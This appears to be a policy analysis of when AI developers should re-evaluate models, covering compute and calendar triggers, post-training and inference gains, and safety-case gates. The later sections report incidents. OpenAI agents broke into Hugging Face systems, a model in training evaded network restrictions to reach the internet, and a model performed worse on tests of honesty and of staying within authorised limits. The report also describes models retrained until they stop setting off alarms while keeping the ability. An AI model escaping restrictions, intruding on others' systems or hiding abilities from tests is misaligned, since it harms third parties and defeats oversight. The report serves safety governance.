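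*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that the jumps disappear, and names modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where they remain. It criticises a measure that counts a result as emergent only if the total rise in score is 100 times the median rise from one model to the next. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get only 8.5 on this measure, despite the jump from 20 to 90. A safety buffer would have to absorb a jump like that if it happened between two tests.

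A developer that estimates its buffer from one small run at each scale could also be misled by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for a run. On an addition task, the results fell into clusters instead of spreading around an average, even with a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though again in small models.

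The scoring explanation seems to account for many, but not all, of the early examples. Most of this evidence comes from small models or ordinary benchmarks such as exams and arithmetic. None of these studies measured how steeply a dangerous ability rises at the frontier, so nobody can use them to derive an interval of two, four or six times. They are still a reason to treat a sixfold buffer as a guess and to prefer an interval that leaves plenty of that buffer unused.

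### What more frequent testing costs

Developers have said little about the resources a round of tests requires, apart from Anthropic's warning that serious evaluations take a lot of time. Anthropic expected world-class specialists to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic when trying to break the safeguards of a more dangerous class of model before deployment. That estimate was not for the fourfold test, but it gives some idea of what thorough work with experts involves.

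Suppose a full round of tests takes two weeks and training stops for it. With growth of 15 times a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 89 weeks. Testing would take 12 of those weeks under a twofold rule, six under a fourfold rule and four under a sixfold rule. If training continues during the tests, the developer avoids the delay but uses up some of the buffer.

A longer interval needs a larger buffer, so the alarm has to be set lower. In the earlier example, a sixfold buffer put the alarm at a success rate of 20 per cent on the tasks. With a twofold interval, a threefold buffer leaves the same 1.5 margin, and the alarm can be set at about 30 per cent, where fewer harmless models would trigger it. False alarms matter commercially because, under Anthropic's policy, even one could stop training while the company investigated.

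Testing more often helps less if the developer responds badly to the results. SaferAI described a developer that goes back to the last checkpoint whenever a model sets off an alarm, changes the data a little and trains again until the model no longer triggers the alarm. The model may then do badly on the tests while keeping the underlying ability. Frequent testing would give such a developer more chances to make this mistake.

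The cost argument is strongest against running every test at every doubling, which a developer does not have to do. Building on Anthropic's idea of running simple tests first, it could run automated tests at each doubling, score them on a smooth measure, and save fine-tuning and expert trials for every fourfold increase or an unexpected jump. This would cost little more than a fourfold rule, but it would help only if the automated tests were sensitive enough. Running a multiple-choice test twice as often won't help if it misses the ability that matters.

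## Covering gains made after pre-training

Post-training improvements can make a finished model much stronger with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute, so a rule triggered by a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in compute would hardly register the change. Anthropic and Google therefore supplemented their compute triggers with time-based ones, measured in months.

### How large the gains are

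*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put these gains on a single scale, using results from other papers. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the estimated factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as a given technique does.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the judge took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

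| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
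| An agent program that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80× |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200× |

Most of the techniques produced gains of more than fivefold, exceeding Anthropic's fourfold interval, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Under a trigger based on raw compute, this would have counted as growth of about 1.01 times.

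Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single figure. The measure gives a huge number whenever extra training compute does little for a task, even if the technique does little too. One of their calculations produced a gain of 1.2 million, a sign that the assumed scaling curve was wrong. Researchers may also report the benchmarks on which their method does best, and most techniques help with a narrower range of tasks than a larger training run would. Still, even half the estimated typical gain would be large compared with the safety buffer. A technique worth a factor of 2.5 would exceed Anthropic's buffer of 1.5.

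The margin has to cover only gains from techniques that appear after the test, because a tester with good elicitation has already used the existing ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best available techniques.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to a newer technique. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems, and the models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was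 about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to training compute.

These estimates rest on few data points and on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was built from. From the Claude models, Epoch AI inferred that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

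Anthropic's 2024 definition of effective compute covered only pretrained models, so reasoning training would not have counted towards the company's fourfold clause, and the time clause had to cover it.

### Two readings of a time clause

Google's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Either phrase could mean calendar time or an amount of work.

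Suppose a developer completes an assessment on 1 January and must do another after six months. Its fine-tuning team works through January and February, moves to another project for four months, and returns on 1 July. The next assessment is due that day if the clause counts calendar time, but not until 1 November if it counts fine-tuning work, because the team has done only two months of it. If the team had instead worked at double the rate without a break, it would have done six months' work by 1 April, and the clause that counts work would have required the earlier assessment.

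| After the assessment on 1 January | Due by the calendar | Due by accumulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning continues at the usual pace | 1 July | 1 July |
| The team stops from March to June | 1 July | 1 November |
| The developer doubles its effort and progress doubles too | 1 July | 1 April |

Anthropic settled the question in the next sentence of its policy by choosing to count calendar time, because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. It kept both sentences in its March 2025 version. Using calendar time makes the clause much easier to check, since an outsider needs only the dates of two assessments. Counting work would require someone, presumably the developer, to decide what a normal month of progress is.

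A calendar-based trigger also covers gains made while the developer does nothing. Anthropic's clause applied to existing models as well as new ones, and the methods it listed included better prompting and agent scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), many of which outsiders invent. In the four months when the fine-tuning team is away, somebody else may publish a better agent program that works with the developer's model. A clause based only on the developer's own work would not cover that gain.

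A calendar clause works poorly when progress speeds up, as in the last row of the table. A developer could instead measure the gain, for example by calculating the compute-equivalent gain every month on a few automated tests and running a full evaluation when it reached a set limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the performance that models can reach after post-training, given their pre-training compute. This ceiling rises consistently with compute, while pretrained models' scores often do not, and the gap between those scores and the ceiling depends on the task. A developer could also use such a ceiling to judge how much room for improvement a model has left, but only on tasks with plenty of published scores, which few dangerous abilities have.

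### How much progress fits into three or six months

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models can improve before a calendar clause requires another evaluation. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person would take. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

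If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows over an interval of n days by a factor of

2^(n/d)

METR found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months and attributes that figure to METR's original chart, but METR reported about seven months for that chart.

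| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 131 days | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Four months | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.2× |

A six-month clause allowed a little less than one doubling between assessments at the older pace, but allows slightly more than two at the fastest pace. To limit growth between assessments to 1.4 times, the amount that used to occur in three months, a developer would have to test about every six weeks at the fastest pace. The six-monthly screens at Microsoft and G42 have the same problem.

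The table probably overstates what a time clause has to cover on its own. METR compares successive frontier models, so the growth includes improvements from pre-training, some of which would set off a compute trigger. A fourfold longer horizon is also not comparable to a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the units are different.

METR's figures are also less certain for recent models. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Of the 31 tasks in the suite that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At the older rate, time horizons would grow 3.2-fold in six months instead of 4.2-fold. METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning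 in September 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range around 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale.

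In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America, models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is wider still in real work. He reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

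Naam's objection is a good reason to expect some dangerous abilities, such as planning an unfamiliar biological project, to grow more slowly than the table shows. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because a program can often check whether an attempt worked.

Other evidence of acceleration doesn't depend on time horizons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November 2026 report on its 11-week study of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. At that rate, the models improve about as much on the benchmarks in six months as they previously did in 11.

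### GPT-5, a stronger model from less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model that a raw-compute trigger would miss. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have required 10^27 operations if it had followed that pattern.

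Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training a smaller model. In its illustration, a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training. OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare under competitive pressure.

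GPT-5 used less raw compute than GPT-4.5, so with GPT-4.5 as the baseline, no trigger that requires growth in raw compute would have fired. An effective-compute trigger might have, depending on what it counts. Epoch AI does not give a ratio between the two models, so suppose GPT-5 used half as much compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in late February 2025 and GPT-5 in early August. If better pre-training methods multiply efficiency by 3 to 6 a year, they would have multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.2 over that period, putting GPT-5's effective compute at 0.8 to 1.1 times GPT-4.5's. A clause that requires a fourfold increase in effective compute and is limited to pretrained models, as Anthropic's was, would almost certainly not have fired.

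If reasoning training is counted, a fourfold trigger probably does fire, though an outsider could not establish this. Assuming that reasoning training gave a tenfold gain and that GPT-5 used half of GPT-4.5's raw compute, effective compute grew fivefold even before any improvement in pre-training. The trigger would not fire if GPT-5 used less than 40 per cent of GPT-4.5's compute, or if the gain was near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100.

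A six-month clock starting with the release of GPT-4.5 would not have run out before GPT-5 arrived either, a little over five months later, though a three-month clock would have. In practice, a developer would be unlikely to rely on these clocks alone for a new flagship model, but the same changes can take place in a model that the developer uses only internally.

The baseline itself is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of both ranges together give 4.6 times as much compute as the low ends, which is more than a whole fourfold interval, although both extremes at once are unlikely. It is also unclear what to include in the total. Epoch AI asks whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model's if the developer uses the large model to write the smaller one's training data.

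GPT-5 was an extreme case of a general pattern in which capabilities rose without a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. A trigger set at four times GPT-4's raw compute would not have fired for either model. On METR's revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes and o3 had one of 121 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

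### Reinforcement learning at scale

Until reasoning training appeared in about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They could therefore multiply post-training compute several times without much effect on the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate of post-training compute growing tenfold every four months.

Suppose a developer keeps the same pretrained model, which took 100 units of compute, and begins with 1 unit of post-training. At that growth rate, total compute rises from 101 units to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after twelve. A twofold trigger on total compute fires after about eight months and a fourfold trigger after about ten, when post-training compute has grown roughly 300-fold. Epoch AI considers each tripling of post-training compute at least as useful as a tripling of pre-training compute,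 so the model could improve a great deal before the first test.

Once post-training takes up a large share of total compute, raw compute becomes a better guide again, but only if the clause counts post-training compute. Growth in post-training compute should also slow, because a developer can no longer multiply it without multiplying the whole budget. Epoch AI doubted in September 2025 that the pace could last much more than a year, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason.

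Reinforcement learning weakens the calendar clock in a different way. A developer can fit a large run between two quarterly dates, as it can with pre-training, and the gain then comes all at once. A separate compute trigger for post-training would deal with this. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, a fourfold trigger on that compute alone would require a test about every ten weeks, and the test could fall in the middle of a run. The developer could apply this trigger without measuring ability, using a count of operations it already has.

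The gains are likely to be uneven. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and Epoch AI expects the returns to remain higher there. After a reinforcement learning run, a developer therefore has more reason to repeat its cyber tests than, for example, its persuasion tests, although it can't safely skip its other tests.

### Larger budgets at run time

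A user can also improve a model's results without training it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested models with much larger token budgets for each task. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when their working memory filled up, they replaced earlier material with a summary.

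| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
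| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the experimenters told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. The gains on the coding benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large.

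The most relevant result for dangerous capabilities comes from a test of ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so the researchers did not find the limit of what the models could do.

Triggers based on training compute or elapsed time do not detect this kind of gain, because a user with enough money can raise the run-time compute budget the day after a test without any change in training compute. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets, so a developer that runs every test with the same small budget may underestimate how much its models have improved from one generation to the next. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against run-time compute instead of a single score.

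*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing run-time computation, gives a hypothetical example of how large the effect could be: an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies the main limit, that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more run-time compute doesn't help. It suggests a second, lower compute threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large run-time budgets. A developer could adapt this idea by setting a shorter interval between evaluations for reasoning models.

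Fine-tuning may not reproduce the benefits of better scaffolding. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found that models trained on records of a scaffolded model's work still performed significantly worse than the original model with its scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that an elaborate search program helped weaker models on machine-learning tasks, while stronger ones did as well with a plain setup, perhaps because developers had already trained them to plan and recover from mistakes. The results are compatible, since the first paper also found that a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning can close the gap. Testers should try a good scaffold in any case, especially on an older model that a new agent program could improve.

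By December 2025, METR had found that seven of twelve published frameworks had provisions on drawing out a model's full capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 25 per cent on how it accounted for post-training gains, and called for more detail on how much further these gains can go in reasoning models.

A developer can partly close the gap by treating an increase in its own run-time budget as a trigger. For example, if it tested a model at 1 million tokens per task, it would have to test again at 10 million before offering customers that much. This works only while the developer controls access. Someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded published ones can choose any budget, so the original test has to allow for the largest budget such a person could afford.

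## Deciding what happens when a trigger fires, and triggers that use no compute figure

Every condition a developer adds to its trigger, whether for compute, elapsed time or run-time budgets, makes the trigger fire more often, and running all the tests each time would take a lot of resources. From October 2024, Anthropic dealt with this by running a less demanding preliminary assessment first, and a comprehensive one only if necessary. Several other developers chose triggers that need no estimate of compute, such as a benchmark score, a comparison with another company's model, or the start of a new stage of development.

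### Anthropic's two steps

The preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" under either the fourfold compute condition or the six-month one. If neither condition was met, Anthropic did not have to test the model further, but its Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment. The officer could do so for changes that neither condition captured, such as the addition of a batch of virology papers to the training data.

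In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to work out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, test whether the model had the necessary abilities, and try to elicit those abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then used a written report to decide whether the existing safeguards were still enough.

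Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards once it could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, even if it had not proved the danger. In an online discussion of the October 2024 policy, an Anthropic employee said that staff often used "yellow line" for the score above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and "red line" for the ability itself. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that testers had fallen well short of eliciting everything a model could do, but said the results were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have raised them enough to reach the thresholds.

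Testing in two steps can save a lot of work. If a preliminary assessment takes two days, a comprehensive one takes 40, and one model in five needs both, the average is 10 days per model instead of 40. But a dangerous model that the preliminary assessment clears never gets the comprehensive one. If the preliminary assessment flags 80 per cent of dangerous models, and the comprehensive one recognises 95 per cent of those, the two together find only 76 per cent. A developer should therefore set quite a low threshold for moving to the comprehensive assessment and accept that many of the models it examines there will turn out to be harmless.

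### How late an assessment could be

Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" but did not say how often. A critic in the same discussion objected that this left the comprehensive assessment without a firm deadline, because Anthropic might not check whether six months had passed until well after they had. The critic wanted Anthropic simply to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

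An Anthropic employee replied that the objection contradicted itself, because the policy already said that. Another participant thought the new wording was meant to set when an assessment starts. The 2023 policy had seemed to require a finished assessment within three months of the last one, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the work will take. This participant saw the gap left by "routinely" as a drafting accident. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no more than six months, but still wanted wording that let outsiders say clearly what each company had committed to.

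The employee was probably right about the intention, but the text supports the critic. Suppose Anthropic completes a comprehensive assessment on 1 January and holds preliminary assessments every four months, on 1 May and 1 September. Six months are up on 1 July, but the company does not check until 1 September. If the comprehensive assessment then takes six weeks, the result arrives in mid-October, nine and a half months after the last one, and Anthropic could say that it had followed its policy throughout. If preliminary assessments are p months apart and a comprehensive one takes d months, the result can come as late as

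6 + p + d

months after the last.

The same gap affects the compute condition. If a preliminary assessment takes place just before effective compute reaches four times the baseline, growth continues unnoticed until the next one. At the rate of 15 times a year used earlier, effective compute could by then have grown by a factor of

4 × 15^(p/12)

With checks every three months, this comes to 7.9, well above the sixfold buffer Anthropic aimed for in 2023. Staying within that buffer would require checks less than eight weeks apart, even if the comprehensive assessment took no time. A low-effort first step therefore needs its own deadline.

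### Benchmark scores and comparisons with other models

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, used the simplest trigger. If one of its models scored more than 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, the company had to put in place a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before developing the model much further or releasing it. METR notes that Magic and xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers. A trigger like Magic's is a sensible way for a small company to avoid building an expensive testing programme before its models are good enough to need one.

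The rule has a few weaknesses. It fires only once, so it can't determine when to test again after a model has passed 50 per cent. If Magic checks the score only at the end of a run, a single large run could take a model from 30 per cent to 80 without a warning. A score near the threshold also partly depends on chance. On a test with 400 problems, the standard error at 50 per cent is 2.5 points, so a model that would solve 52 per cent of such problems in the long run has about a one in five chance of scoring 50 or less. Finally, a programming benchmark is a much better early warning for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although Magic's policy covered both.

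G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, started from other companies' results. If its model scored lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model whose evaluators had found it to be clearly below a capability threshold, G42 could presume that its model was below the threshold too. Otherwise it had to look more closely. This approach reuses expensive work that others have already done, but it suits only developers well behind the leaders, because a leading developer has no stronger model to compare with.

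The presumption holds only if models that score higher on the benchmarks are also more dangerous. Suppose the outside company removed virology papers from its training data and G42 did not. The outside model could score 70 per cent on a general biology test and still be unable to help with a virus, while G42's model scores 60 per cent and can. G42 also inherits any weakness in the outside company's elicitation. The rule is still useful in one respect, because the level at which G42 has to do its own tests stops rising once leading developers can no longer rule out an ability in their new models. After that, only older models are available for comparison.

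METR's template for developers below the frontier starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and a threshold for general capability, followed by "pre-hazard" thresholds. It leaves the thresholds for hazardous abilities to a separate set of measures for frontier models. A company can therefore adopt the early steps without having worked out how to test for hazardous abilities, which is harder.

### Leading indicators and reference classes

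Under the framework that METR surveyed in December 2025, Microsoft first tests models for abilities, such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering, that it expects to emerge before dangerous ones. It tests for these leading indicators at set stages of training, before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier-level abilities then gets a deeper assessment, which rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical.

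The six-month limit gives Microsoft's initial automated test a deadline, which Anthropic's lacked. The result that should lead to the deeper assessment is still unspecified. In the passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds for the risk levels as offering flexibility while the field is still learning. That is reasonable for judging a complicated set of results, but the initial test needs a cut-off, or two people looking at the same scores could disagree about whether the deeper assessment is due.

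Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the company's own expectations as the trigger. For each frontier model, Meta sets out the expected abilities, deployment plans and expected compute needs, and uses these to choose a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models as well as its own. Throughout development, it compares the model with that class and watches for the abilities that its threat scenarios require. These indicators trigger further evaluations. For instance, once a model reaches a certain standard in coding, Meta would typically test whether it could contribute to cyberattacks.

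A method like this can detect an unexpected result in the middle of a training run. If comparable models score between 55 and 65 per cent on a coding test and a half-trained model already scores 75, Meta has a reason to investigate, whatever the compute figures show. But whether a score is surprising depends on which class of models Meta uses for comparison, and 75 would look ordinary against a stronger class. A stronger class should also lead Meta to expect more risk and plan more tests from the start, so choosing one does not automatically weaken the process. However, Meta does not give a rule for choosing the class.

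Meta's framework handles the baseline problem better for compute than for other improvements. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on the risks of a new model, and a significant update needs a new report if it uses substantially more computing resources than the total used for the last version that had one. Small increases across successive updates therefore add up. By contrast, "non-material" changes through fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools inherit the underlying model's risk rating, even if they improve relevant abilities. Ten such changes might together make a large difference, and the framework does not specify when they become material.

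Meta also applies a trigger before it tries out a new model on a small percentage of users, as companies often do before a full release. It says it will do a preliminary assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than earlier models it has tried out or released. Meta must therefore forecast the model's capabilities before assessing them, though comparing the model with the reference class should give it some basis for the forecast.

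Amazon re-tests deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully increase their abilities. This trigger needs no measurement to fire, and the test comes before customers receive the new version. However, someone at Amazon has to decide in advance whether an update is major, and a company could avoid the rule by splitting one large update into several small ones. The rule also would not cover better scaffolding that an outsider builds around an unchanged model.

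### Gates at stages of development

A stage gate is stricter than a trigger that only requires a test, because the developer cannot move the model to the next stage until the test result is satisfactory. Companies have long treated public release as a gated stage. Earlier stages include starting a training run, resuming it after a pause, and first letting the company's own staff use the model.

Internal use needs a gate because employees may connect a new model to the company's code and computers months before the public sees it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not tested for. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added safeguards and then restored access on a limited basis. A gate can stop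 only the problems that somebody has thought to test for, so it makes sense to give a few people access first. For Astra, a later model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, before broader internal deployment.

A gate at the start of a training run comes earlier still, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides a basis for one. It requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" capability level, and during development for models that reach "Critical", even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

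### OpenAI's training runs in 2026

OpenAI first used this rule in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and did so before it confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical.

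A separate incident in July had already interrupted training. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cites both this incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Before proceeding, the company wanted to use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

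OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had by then put new safety and security requirements in place, and some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Neither post gives a score or other measurable condition for the restart, so outsiders cannot tell how close the evidence came to the standard, or whether OpenAI had fixed that standard before it saw the results.

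OpenAI soon stopped again, after a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September and obtained limited access to the internet. The halt in training and evaluation of the most capable models lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, because the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within what the user had authorised, according to press reports recounted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the test results stopped the release but did not rule out more training.

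OpenAI attributed its training pauses to incidents and to evidence about a model's abilities, and did not mention a set amount of compute or a date. A developer cannot schedule such events, but it can decide beforehand how to respond. For example, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

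### Safety cases before a run continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to deployment.

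A safety case requires a developer to stop training unless it can give good reasons to continue, whereas a fourfold trigger lets it continue until a test gives a bad result. Missing or ambiguous evidence therefore counts against the run under a safety case, which would help when nobody has a reliable test for an ability. But it also makes the decision depend on the quality of an argument, and a team that wants to continue training will probably find its own argument persuasive.

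OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese business news site, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

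A rule that one veto is enough is strong on paper, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be an enormous improvement.

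The wording also leaves the timing open, as "routinely" did. A reinforcement-learning run can last for weeks, and "before continuing" could mean once at the start, at every saved checkpoint, or only after an interruption. The plan for new problems helps if staff notice that the original argument no longer holds. An expiry condition would be clearer, such as having a case lapse after four weeks or when the run's compute has doubled, whichever comes first. That would reintroduce a numerical trigger within the gate.

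By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The post says only that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. It applies to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

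In December, OpenAI went on to propose thresholds that several companies would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, but left the thresholds open. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

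perplexity = e^loss

In the earlier example, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.94 represented more than a fourfold increase in effective compute. The same fall lowers perplexity by only about 6 per cent, from 7.39 to 6.96, so companies would have to agree on a precise figure. They would also have to use the same text and the same method of calculating the average, because dividing the text into different tokens changes the result. Perplexity could not be the only measure, because it can miss gains from reinforcement learning.

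### Comparing the triggers

A developer choosing among these rules should ask whether the trigger can fire before a dangerous ability exists, whether an outsider can verify it, how a company might game it, and what it costs.

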